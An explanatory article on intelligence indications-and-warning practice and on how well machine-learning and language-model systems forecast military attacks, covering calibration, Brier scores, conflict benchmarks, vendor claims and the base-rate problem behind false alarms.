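# Machine-Learning Forecasts of Military Attack and the Verification of Warning Indicators

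## What is indications and warning, and where does a predictive model enter it?

Indications and warning is the intelligence work of watching for signs of a coming attack and telling decision makers in time to respond. Armies have always done some of this, but it became a separate job with its own staff in the early Cold War, when the United States feared that the Soviet Union or its allies might strike without declaring war. American agencies began listing signs to watch for in about 1948. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning, described the method in a classified textbook in the early 1970s. A shorter public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002.

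Warning staffs can now also use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past cases and use new data to estimate, for instance, the chance that a neighbouring state will attack within the next month. It is hard to decide how much weight to give such an estimate beside indicators that people have checked one by one, and doing so requires some understanding of how those people work.

### How a warning staff works

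Before any crisis, the staff writes a list of indicators, which are observable events or conditions it expects to see if an adversary is preparing to attack, such as field hospitals moving forward. Grabo gives three sources for the items. One is logic and long precedent, since every attacker has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and order them to attack. Another is the adversary's military doctrine. The third, which is the best but also the scarcest, is what the adversary did in its last real war or crisis. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, American analysts refined a number of items on their lists for Soviet and Warsaw Pact forces. The lists tend to grow because collectors need specific things to look for, so "mobilisation" becomes a dozen particular steps in calling up reservists.

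Grabo distinguishes an indicator, which is a step that the adversary should or may take, from an *indication*, which is information that the adversary is taking it. The distinction keeps analysts' expectations separate from reports of what is happening. An indication can be a confirmed fact, a photograph, a rumour, or the absence of something expected.

Early indicator lists grouped preparations as long-range, intermediate or short-range. Most later lists dropped these categories because events repeatedly failed to fit them. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, and waited there for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army completed all its preparations in a few days. Indicators are therefore better evidence of whether an attack is coming than of when it will come.

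The next step is collection, and the staff should expect to see few of the indicators. Even a major crisis involves only a small part of a full list, and collectors will see only part of that. Grabo favours organising these fragments in a plain chronology. The analyst enters each development in a line or so under the date it happened, not the date the report arrived, and includes doubtful items, marked as such. The analyst may then notice that a report that seemed to mean nothing when it arrived describes something from the same week as two other reports.

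The staff then has to verify that each reported indicator is real, current and correctly identified. If a photograph appears to show a field hospital, for example, the staff checks that it is one and that the picture isn't a month old. Verification takes time. In an example from Grabo, order-of-battle analysts, who track which units an army has and where they are, needed ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, because they wanted positive evidence on each unit. A warning analyst reasons more loosely, inferring that if one unit near the border has issued its ammunition, others probably have too. Grabo prefers the looser reasoning in a crisis, arguing that delay can be fatal and that intelligence has usually underestimated the size of a buildup. However, most of the cases in the book ended in war or invasion,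 so they show the harm of waiting for proof much better than the harm of acting without it.

Grabo argues that somebody has to ask whether each piece of information looks like preparation for war, for something short of war, or for nothing in particular, because ticking items off a list has never produced a warning. The analyst is estimating the item's diagnostic value, which is how much more often the indicator appears before an attack than before an exercise, a bluff or nothing. Troops leave barracks before both exercises and invasions, so their departure has little diagnostic value. Grabo puts more weight on expensive and disruptive steps, such as calling up half a million reservists for extended service, because a government that only wants to bluff has cheaper ways to do it. Grabo mentions Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, as the best-known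 formal system for this kind of weighing, but considers the mathematics optional as long as somebody examines every item.

The staff tries to judge both what the adversary can do (its capability) and what it means to do (its intention). An old military precept holds that intelligence should judge only capability. Grabo accepts this for a field commander, who must prepare for whatever the enemy is able to do, but rejects it for a national staff, whose government wants to know what is going to happen. Grabo argues that capabilities are less certain than people assume. Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the offensive in Korea in November 1950, for example, were probably at least twice as large as most estimates. Grabo also argues that an extraordinary buildup is often the best single evidence of intention, since states do not ordinarily undertake one without expecting to use it. A state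 may also build up its forces to frighten its neighbour into a settlement. Grabo replies that if the state would have attacked without the settlement, it did intend to attack, and the analyst who thought so was right. This seems fair as history, but it makes the forecast harder to score afterwards.

Finally, the staff has to convey the warning to policymakers. Grabo treats it as an axiom that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", and adds that the policymaker must know they have been warned. The book's main illustration is Korea, where American and allied forces first detected Chinese troops on about 26 October 1950. By 15 November the interagency committee in Washington had reached a judgement that gave substantial, if not very emphatic, warning of a major Chinese intervention. The judgement was more or less right but made no difference, as nobody ordered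 a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences before the great Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

### Signals, noise and time

The field also takes the terms *signals* and *noise* from RAND Corporation researcher Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Signals are information that points to the coming attack. Noise is all the other information that arrives with them, including a good deal that points elsewhere. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) recounts Wohlstetter's finding that the United States had the relevant information but lost it among the irrelevant. There was also respectable evidence at the time for the wrong interpretations, which looked wrong only afterwards.

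A developer who chooses a model's inputs by studying past attacks already knows which reports turned out to signal an attack. Analysts at the time did not know this, and the model's users won't know it about the reports they receive. Data that clearly separate war from peace in the historical record may have been much more ambiguous when they arrived.

Strategic warning is given weeks to years ahead and tactical warning hours to days ahead, though Grabo concedes that strategic warning has no single accepted definition. In Grabo's strict sense, tactical warning comes only when radar or front-line troops detect forces already moving towards their target. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Kent Center, distinguishes the two by purpose. Tactical warning is meant to stop or blunt a specific attack, while strategic warning helps officials decide which general dangers deserve preparation before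 any specific sign appears. The two distinctions usually agree in practice, because a government with a year's warning can buy equipment or move a division, and one with six hours can get its aircraft off the ground.

### Where a model fits

A model can enter this work at several points, and what comes out is different at each.

The most modest use is detecting objects in imagery. The model draws boxes on satellite or drone pictures, each with a label and a score, such as "bridging vehicle, 0.91", doing some of the searching a human would otherwise do. Each box is a candidate indication that somebody still has to verify, and it does not predict whether an attack is coming.

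Anomaly flagging needs a record of ordinary activity, such as ship positions, rail traffic and the volume of radio messages. The model compares today's activity with that record and produces a flag or a score for how unusual it is. The weak point is deciding what counts as ordinary. Grabo remarks that daily judgements that all is normal can rest on very superficial knowledge and still be right, because things are normal about 95 percent of the time. A model trained on the same thin coverage will have the same blind spots. An anomaly also isn't necessarily a sign of attack, since a rail workers' strike would produce one too.

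Risk scoring combines many inputs for each country or border (troop positions, political tension, past conflicts) into a single score or rank. Staff use the scores to decide where to look first. A score of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80 percent chance of anything, and the danger is not necessarily twice as great for a country that scores 8 as for one that scores 4.

The most ambitious use is to estimate the probability of an attack by a given date, with the attack defined as a specific event such as "ground forces cross this border within 30 days". The inputs can be much the same as for risk scoring, but they are arranged in time and matched with a record of which past situations ended in attack. Seerist, a vendor in this market, describes forecasting models for warning work that track economic stress, military movements and shifts in sentiment by location over time, and presents them as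 a support for human expertise, though a vendor's description is not evidence of accuracy.

Even with a good estimate of the probability of attack, an analyst must still decide whether to issue a warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice formally. The analyst observes signals, some of them correlated, and updates the probabilities of the possible scenarios. The analyst then decides whether to alert the decision maker now or wait until more is known, which depends on how fast the crisis is moving as well as on how likely the attack is.

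The indicator method was also not designed to produce dated probabilities. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz argues that it tracks changes in an opponent's operational posture that make dangerous activity more likely. Wirtz says it fell out of fashion because officials and the public came to expect specific predictions of who will attack, where, how and when, early enough to stop the attack. Wirtz cites the prediction of the Japanese attack on Midway in 1942 as a success of this kind, but regards such successes as exceptions, partly because of the limits of theory and partly because of bureaucracies and human minds. Grabo expects more on intention, and wants the staff to judge how probable hostile action is. On timing, Grabo is close to Wirtz, and treats the judgement that an attack is probable as unrelated to whether it is imminent. A model that estimates the probability of an attack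 in the next 30 days is therefore attempting the part of the job that experienced practitioners trusted least. It may do better than they did, but the long record of indicator work is not evidence that it will.

### Three things called confidence

People in this field use the word "confidence" for three different quantities, and a briefing can easily slide from one to another.

A *model score* is the number a model attaches to its output, like the 0.91 on the bridging vehicle. Developers often call it the model's confidence. It usually runs from 0 to 1, like a probability, but it can be read as one only if about 91 percent of the objects scored as bridging vehicles at 0.91 really are bridging vehicles.

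An *event probability* is the chance that something happens in the world, such as an attack by the end of the month.

*Analytic confidence* is how far an analyst trusts the basis for a judgement, which includes the number and quality of the sources, the soundness of the reasoning, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Suppose two analysts both put the probability of an attack at 50 percent. The first has excellent sources inside a government that has not decided whether to attack, while the second has almost no information. A single new report should change the second analyst's estimate much more than the first's.

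US intelligence rules separate the probability of an event from analysts' confidence in their judgement. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203, binds all American intelligence agencies. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior readers who could not tell which of the two they were getting. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried using percentages for the probability that a judgement was valid and letters for confidence in the source material, but it gave up the system.

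Likelihood and analytic confidence are not fully separate. Thin evidence can support "probably" but hardly "almost certainly", so an analyst who calls an invasion almost certain and then professes low confidence contradicts himself. Agencies have also disagreed about what counts as "high" or "moderate" confidence. The distinction still matters for models, because a commander who hears that "the system is 90 percent confident" may think the figure describes the quality of the evidence, when it is a model score or at best an event probability. Analytic confidence in the model's output has to come from people who know what data went in and how the model has performed before.

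### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring how well a model or a staff has performed requires counting how often its past decisions were right and wrong. Suppose a state watches its neighbour's army and decides every week whether to warn of an attack within some fixed period. Each decision has one of four outcomes: a warning followed by an attack, a warning followed by no attack, an attack without a warning, or neither a warning nor an attack.

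| | Attack follows within the period | No attack follows within the period |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Staff does not warn** | Miss | Correct silence |

How many weeks count as hits, misses, false alarms or correct silences depends on the skill of whoever is warning, heavily on how rare attacks are, and on two choices. A model produces probabilities, so someone must pick the level above which a probability counts as a warning. Lowering that level will generally turn some misses into hits and some correct silences into false alarms, even though the model hasn't changed. Someone must also choose how soon an attack has to follow a warning for the warning to count as a hit. A staff that warned in May 1968, when Soviet units reached the Czechoslovak border, would have scored a false alarm with a period of 30 days and a hit with a period of four months.

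Some cases fit the table badly whatever choices are made. If the neighbour meant to attack and then got what it wanted by negotiation, the table records a false alarm, although by Grabo's reasoning the analyst had read the neighbour correctly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues for a spectrum with several dimensions and objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports this argument. Wirtz lists it as a success because American intelligence found the Soviet missiles before they were an accomplished fact. Grabo emphasises that the discovery was slow, and that one group of analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin and another on Latin America, without either connecting the two. The judgement of November 1950 on Chinese intervention in Korea would count as a hit, although it changed nothing on the ground.

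## How well do models forecast attacks, and can their stated confidence be trusted?

Developers call software "predictive" whether it ranks countries by their risk of civil war over the next two years or marks where drones will probably strike tomorrow. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other. A warning staff cares most about a somewhat different task, judging whether an army that has not attacked is about to do so.

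### What the systems predict, and how far ahead

In April 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint review of the field. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) read the recent literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and sorted the models they found into three types.

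| What the model predicts | Time window | What goes in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political instability, as a score for a country or region | Years | Large datasets on conditions that make conflict more likely | Often repeats what experts already know |
| The outcome of an event people already expect, such as an election | Months | Polls, economic data, past results | Sensitive to changes in the input data |
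| The location of events, such as where troops may go next | Days to weeks | Satellite images, news, social media | Covers small areas for a short time |

The time windows in the table are approximate. Balakrishnan and colleagues also write that models of expected events tend to work over weeks rather than months, and that developers often limit location models to a week or less. On instability scores, they point out that policymakers hardly need a model to know that Denmark will probably be more stable than Niger in two years.

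A forecast that ground forces will cross a border within 30 days fits none of the three types well. An election model only has to estimate who will win a vote that will take place on a known date, whereas an invasion may never happen. A location model mostly tracks units that are already moving or fighting, and an instability score doesn't specify a date.

The review concluded that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy. One reason is that data are scarce. Wars and coups are rare, governments and researchers have recorded them unsystematically, and most datasets hold a few dozen or a few hundred cases, but the interviewees wanted tens of thousands. Weather forecasters have a much easier task because even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which they know a great deal about. The other reason is that attacks depend on the decisions of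 a few leaders, who may be impulsive, hide their intentions, or not have made up their minds. Even excellent secret intelligence often fails to establish what a leader will do. The review concluded that models would be more useful for tracking the build-up of risk and working out what might follow a shock than for predicting when the shock will occur.

AI has improved a great deal since April 2025, as the authors expected. But better software does not create more wars to learn from, and it cannot detect a decision that nobody has made yet. So the verdict needs checking against newer results, which requires a way to score probabilities.

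### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if events it gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, an evaluator gathers all forecasts near 80 percent, counts how many of the predicted events happened, and does the same at other levels. Nobody can check the calibration of a single forecast, because an attack that happens is consistent with any stated probability above zero.

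To be useful, a model has to be well calibrated and also give higher probabilities before the event than at other times. If it rains on 30 percent of days in a city, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the mean of (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives an attack 80 percent scores 0.04 if it comes and 0.64 if it does not. Raising the forecast to 99 percent improves the score slightly if the attack comes (from 0.04 to 0.0001) and worsens it much more if it does not (from 0.64 to 0.98).

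The Brier score is also a *proper* scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If the same forecaster exaggerates to 90 percent to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as for answering 50 percent.

Brier scores are comparable only across similar questions. In one tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who knew only that and answered 20 percent every time would have scored 0.16. For an event that happens in one period out of a hundred, always answering 0 percent earns a near-perfect 0.01 without any skill. A vendor's low Brier score therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how often the event occurred and what a simple rule would have scored.

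Developers can often correct poor calibration by taking old forecasts with known outcomes, fitting a curve from the stated probability to the observed frequency, and passing new forecasts through the curve. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that one such method, Platt scaling, improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is modest, but it means the raw probabilities were off. Fitting the curve requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has hundreds of these for one state invading another. Any correction for the rarity of attacks also requires someone to choose a base rate.

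### A public system, step by step

Model performance is easiest to see in academic conflict forecasting, because the researchers publish their data, forecasts and scores. Peace researchers in Uppsala and Oslo developed the main system, VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System). *The geometry of conflict* (2026) treats VIEWS as the field's leading benchmark and one of the few systems that publish monthly forecasts for small map cells, up to 36 months ahead.

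The VIEWS team also organises a prediction challenge. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich that ranked first at the level of map cells, on real forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. The way it works is fairly typical of this family of models.

The data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in armed conflict, largely from news reports. The challenge divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 cells, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. It gives the number of people who died in each cell, for every month since 1990, in fighting that involved a state. News reports miss an unknown amount of violence.

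Automated coding of events can add further errors. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had small open-weight language models classify events in Nigeria and Cameroon, and the models got 62 to 79 percent right. One labelled about 18 percent of battles as violence against civilians. Two models that the researchers had trained on African conflict data got 94 to 97 percent right. A forecasting model trained on the less accurate labels would learn the same errors.

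The next step converts the records into features, which are the model's numerical inputs. These include recent deaths in the cell, the time since the last death, violence in neighbouring cells, population, terrain, natural resources, climate and some economic data. Many of them hardly change from month to month. Mountainous terrain, for example, may help explain why a district has seen fighting for decades, but it cannot show that fighting will start in a particular month.

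The Munich model works in two stages. A classifier made of many decision trees estimates the probability that anybody will die in the cell that month. A second model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die if any do. The output is a set of 1,000 simulated death counts. If the classifier gives a 3 percent chance of deaths, 30 of the counts come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros. The team trained separate models for each month from 3 to 14 months ahead.

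The challenge scores forecasts with a measure that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to whole distributions of numbers. Zero is again a perfect score. The Munich team tested the model on six years of data, giving it only data through October of the year before each test year. They compared it with two rules that repeat the past year's violence and with a forecast of no deaths anywhere.

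| Test year | Munich model | Repeat the cell's last 12 months | Repeat the last 12 months of the cell and its neighbours | No deaths anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

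The model scored best every year, so it has real skill. Its lead over the rule that repeats violence in the cell and its neighbours ranged from about a third of one percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2023. In 2018 and 2023, predicting no deaths anywhere beat both rules that repeat the past. This was possible because fewer than 0.4 percent of cells see a death in an average month. Mittermaier and colleagues ran simulations to interpret such narrow margins and concluded that they probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. The model also had a clear lead when they looked only at countries and years with some violence.

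Every method, including the model, scored several times worse for 2021 and 2022 than for the other years. Those were the deadliest years of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The measure rises and falls almost exactly with the total number of deaths, and no method forecast close to the actual number.

These results depend heavily on the size of the area. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which also uses VIEWS as its benchmark, counted 77 countries, or 40 percent of the total, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Predicting whether a country will have any deaths in a year is much easier than predicting deaths in one cell in one month, so a claim of 95 percent accuracy is meaningless without the area and period it covers.

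### Continuing wars and new ones

Most of these models' skill comes from data on where people have recently been killed in conflict. In *The Currents of Conflict*, von der Maase (2025) built a model for Africa using only data on past violence and tested it on 2015 to 2017. It beat a VIEWS model that used every category of data. Only VIEWS' best ensemble, which had hundreds more features, did marginally better over the full 36 months, and von der Maase's model outperformed it in the first three. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) then set new best scores for Africa and the Middle East with a neural network that also used only past violence.

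Past violence predicts future violence well because wars last, resume and spread to neighbouring districts. It may also reflect local conditions that nobody measures, such as a broken ceasefire or a collapse of local authority. But a border that has been at peace for thirty years has no recent violence on record, so the strongest predictor cannot help a model forecast an attack there.

The Munich model's errors follow this pattern. It was better at predicting where people would die than when. For example, it missed significant violence in a cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where more than 99 percent of its simulated counts were zero. Its typical false alarms were close to active fighting, where it raised the risk for a whole cluster of cells but violence struck only some of them. An average over all cells mixes both kinds of case, and a model can have a good average because its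 forecasts are accurate for wars already under way.

Von der Maase also reports an AUC of 0.93, which means that the model gives a randomly chosen violent cell-month a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful one 93 percent of the time. The same model has an average precision of 0.27, so that, averaged over the possible warning levels, only about 27 percent of warnings were followed by violence. A vendor could truthfully quote the AUC alone, and a commander who heard it would probably expect far fewer false alarms than the average precision implies.

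How far ahead such models can forecast is still unsettled. VIEWS publishes forecasts up to three years ahead. *The geometry of conflict* chooses six months as the best compromise, arguing that three months may be too short for a warning system and twelve is probably too long for a model of changing events to forecast reliably.

VIEWS is a respectable system, but its results are weak evidence about how well models forecast invasions. It predicts deaths, and most of the fighting in the regions it covers at this level of detail is civil war. A model could therefore rank first in all of these tables without ever having forecast an attack by one state on another.

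### Language models as forecasters

Forecasting systems built on large language models work from a written question rather than training on a grid of past violence. Given a question such as whether a government will fall by 31 March, the system searches the news and produces a probability. The better systems break the question into parts, query several models and combine their answers. Such systems can at least attempt a question about a peaceful border, because they can use news reports of what the two governments are saying and doing.

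Models have improved quickly at forecasting. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested the leading models of the day on 464 Metaculus questions. Their Brier scores were better than the human crowd's but significantly worse than those of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. ForecastBench, a continuing test of both AI systems and superforecasters, shows how the gap then closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that Brier scores improved by 0.015 over the year to October 2025, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for Grok 4.20, with superforecasters still 0.017 ahead of the best models. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google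 DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

AI has also done well in live forecasting contests. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a tournament in which a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points a year earlier.

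Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection is fair against ForecastBench, but it does not apply to the Metaculus results, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

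A problem that matters more for warning is that a system can do well on many ForecastBench questions by staying close to the crowd's forecast (Dominus, 2026, *The copier line*). These questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the test gives each forecaster the current price. By 11 August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. A warning staff asking about a secret deployment has no such price to use.

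ForecastBench generates its other questions by applying templates to regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and ACLED's records of conflict events. These questions resemble the VIEWS task because in both, a good forecaster looks up the recent level and projects it forward. AI systems reached parity on these questions first, in May 2026.

Past attacks are hard to use as tests, because a model trained on text about the invasion of Ukraine, for example, already has the outcome in its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers told language models to pretend not to know an outcome. It found a 52 percent gap in Brier score between these forecasts and forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome. Search tools can also reveal the outcome by returning articles with the wrong date. Several early claims of superhuman forecasting relied on tests on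 past events. Unless developers train a model only on text from before an attack, its record on surprise attacks can grow no faster than new ones occur.

Warning also requires forecasters to revise their estimates sensibly as reports arrive. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites the EvolveCast study, which found that language models revised their forecasts inconsistently and too little in response to new evidence. Bot developers also report more basic errors, in which a bot mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain answer. Many of the winning developers now cap their bots' probabilities, because one confident error can erase a season's gains.

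The best AI forecasters are therefore about as good as the best people on ordinary questions that public information can answer. This makes part of the 2025 verdict out of date. A warning staff that would pay for a panel of superforecasters has good reason to consult a model that matches them. But these contests mix economics, elections, technology, sport and war, so average scores are weak evidence of how well models forecast surprise attacks, which the best people also have a poor record of predicting.

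### Military systems and their missing figures

Armed forces and their suppliers have made stronger claims. The best-known claim is about Rhombus Power, a Californian company whose system reportedly gave an 80 percent probability of a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine about four months before it began in February 2022. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite this "reportedly accurate" prediction as a sign of what AI could offer. They also cite Raven Sentry, which the US military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan.

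If the Rhombus report is right, the forecast was impressive, since many observers at the time doubted that Russia would invade because it seemed to have too much to lose. But the public account leaves out nearly everything needed to judge the forecast, including the exact event and deadline that the 80 percent referred to, the probabilities in the weeks before and after, and the number of other invasions to which the system gave a high probability. The system's forecast for April 2021 would be especially useful, because Russia also massed troops near Ukraine that spring and did not invade. A system that gave 10 percent in April and 80 percent in October could tell the two build-ups apart, whereas one that gave 80 percent both times was only detecting that troops had massed.

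US Northern Command's Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) began in 2020 and involved all eleven American combatant commands by the third round, in July 2021. The software alerted staff to anomalies, such as an unusual number of vehicles in a car park, so that they could point another sensor there. General Glen VanHerck, who then led Northern Command, said this could give days of warning instead of hours or minutes.

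VanHerck's claim is about speed. Finding a change sooner is valuable, but the public claims about GIDE did not include the number of alerts, the share that turned out to matter, or the number of changes the software missed. An experiment in which no adversary attacks can produce false alarms but no hits, so it cannot measure the detection rate for real attacks.

The most recent example is Model No. 13, a drone-strike model that NATO and Ukraine presented in Vilnius in October 2026. UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks* reports, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, that the model uses historical data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to predict the intensity, area, time and drone type of Russian attacks near the front "with a high degree of probability". According to a representative of the NATO–Ukraine centre that supported the work,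 cited in Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO* (in Romanian), the system divides a zone from 5 to 50 kilometres beyond the line of contact into cells. For each cell, it forecasts the next day's expected intensity of strikes and reconnaissance, with a range of possible values.

Giving a range is good practice, but the ministry has published no accuracy figures and has not said what period the data cover, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Атаки российских дронов на Украину спрогнозируют с помощью ИИ*. "A high degree of probability" could mean that most warned cells see a strike, or that most strikes fall in warned cells, and a system can do either one while failing badly at the other. The ministry also hasn't reported how many warned cells saw no strike, or how the system compares with simply predicting that tomorrow's strikes will fall where today's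 did.

That rule may be hard to beat. Russian drones attack along the front every day, so the developers have an enormous number of recent examples and can score the model again each morning. These are about the best conditions for military forecasting, and Model No. 13 may well perform well. But its task is similar to forecasting a continuing war, and success along an active front would not show that a similar model could foresee the opening of a new one.

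### How little a short record proves

If the Rhombus forecast happened exactly as reported, the model gave 80 percent to an event that then occurred, where a coin flip would have given it 50 percent. That one success favours the model over the coin by 1.6 to 1 (0.8 divided by 0.5), which is very little. If the model also gave 80 percent to an invasion that never came, it gave the actual outcome only 20 percent, which is 0.4 times the coin's 50 percent. Multiplying the two ratios (1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64) puts the coin slightly ahead.

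A longer run of forecasts gives better evidence of a model's skill, but the evidence builds slowly. If a model gives an 80 percent chance of attack on ten separate occasions and the attack comes on eight of them, its calibration looks perfect, and the outcomes are about 7 times as likely under its forecasts as under a coin's 50 percent. This is decent evidence that the model forecasts better than a coin, but much weaker evidence that it forecasts better than an experienced analyst who would have said 70 percent each time.

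A short record can also make a model look better or worse than it is. A model whose warnings are right 90 percent of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7 percent of the time, so an army could discard an excellent system because of bad luck. A model that is right only 70 percent of the time will get nine or ten out of ten right about 15 percent of the time. Even a perfect score doesn't establish that a model is highly accurate, because one that is right 75 percent of the time will get all ten right about once in 18 tries.

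These calculations assume ten separate cases. Ten weekly warnings about the same army on the same border are closer to one case, since whatever caused the model's error in the first week is probably still causing it in the tenth. A state might wait decades for ten independent build-ups, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

Selective publicity makes it harder to tell skill from luck. If twenty companies each had an independent one-in-five chance of calling a particular invasion by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would be almost 99 percent. Only the successful companies would have reason to tell the press. Logging every forecast before the outcome is known, as the forecasting platforms do, and publishing the failures with the successes would correct this bias. Even then, the scores are quite noisy. In the last quarter of 2024, the Metaculus professionals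 beat the bots by 8.9 points per question, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a tie.

### Confidence in an unfamiliar crisis

Even a model with a long and honest record can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for a particular kind of crisis. Suppose a model gave an 80 percent chance of attack on 1,000 occasions, and an attack followed on 800 of them. Of these occasions, 900 were familiar crises, of which 765 (85 percent) ended in attack, and 100 were crises of a new kind, of which 35 (35 percent) did. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but a commander who sees 80 percent on the screen in both kinds of crisis would slightly underestimate the risk in the familiar ones and greatly overestimate it in the new ones.

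A decision tree, for example, sorts each new case into one of the groups it formed from past cases, and its output reflects what happened in that group. It has no group for cases unlike any of the past ones. If the neighbour has begun to mobilise through commercial lorry firms, or has moved its reserves into permanent camps near the border, the tree will still group the case with the past build-ups that look most similar on the features it uses. The resulting probability may be high, low or in between, and a reader cannot tell from it that the comparison was poor.

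Some of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from chance, and some comes from missing data or a poor model. More data can reduce only the second kind. Mittermaier and colleagues note that the two are hard to separate in conflict forecasting, because what looks like chance may be missing information, for example about the motives of the main actors. Their forecasts give a range of outcomes, which is more informative than a single number. But the range is based on past cases, so it may not widen when the present case is unlike them.

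Language models are trained on text about many kinds of crisis and can search for today's news, so they may handle an unfamiliar build-up better than a model trained on a grid would. But *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark in which their accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years as their training data aged. Giving them current articles reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, treats how far their success carries over to less standard questions as an open problem. About a year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. Governments face such questions when, for example, they need to know whether a neighbour will attack if talks collapse.

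Before a crisis, a warning staff can ask the developer for the range of every input in the training data and for the model's calibration record broken down by type of case. If the neighbour later has more troops on the border than in any month of the training data, the staff at least knows that a forecast of 80 percent is an extrapolation. For the rarest and most dangerous cases, the calibration record may include only two or three past crises, or none.

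## Why can an accurate model still produce mostly false alarms?

A model can have low error rates and still give mostly false warnings, because weeks without an attack vastly outnumber weeks with one. Consider again the state that watches its neighbour's army and decides each week whether to warn of an attack in the coming week. Suppose attacks begin in 1 week in 1,000. The state's model warns of 90 percent of attacks (its detection rate) and also warns for 1 percent of the weeks without one (its false-alarm rate). These rates are generous, since no public record of invasion forecasts comes close to them.

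In 10,000 weeks there are 10 attacks, and the model warns of 9 of them. It also warns in about 100 of the other 9,990 weeks. Only 9 of the roughly 109 warnings, or about 8.3 percent, are right.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule does the same sum for any set of numbers. The probability of an attack after a warning is the chance of a correct warning divided by the chance of any warning, correct or false:

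P(attack, given a warning) = (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

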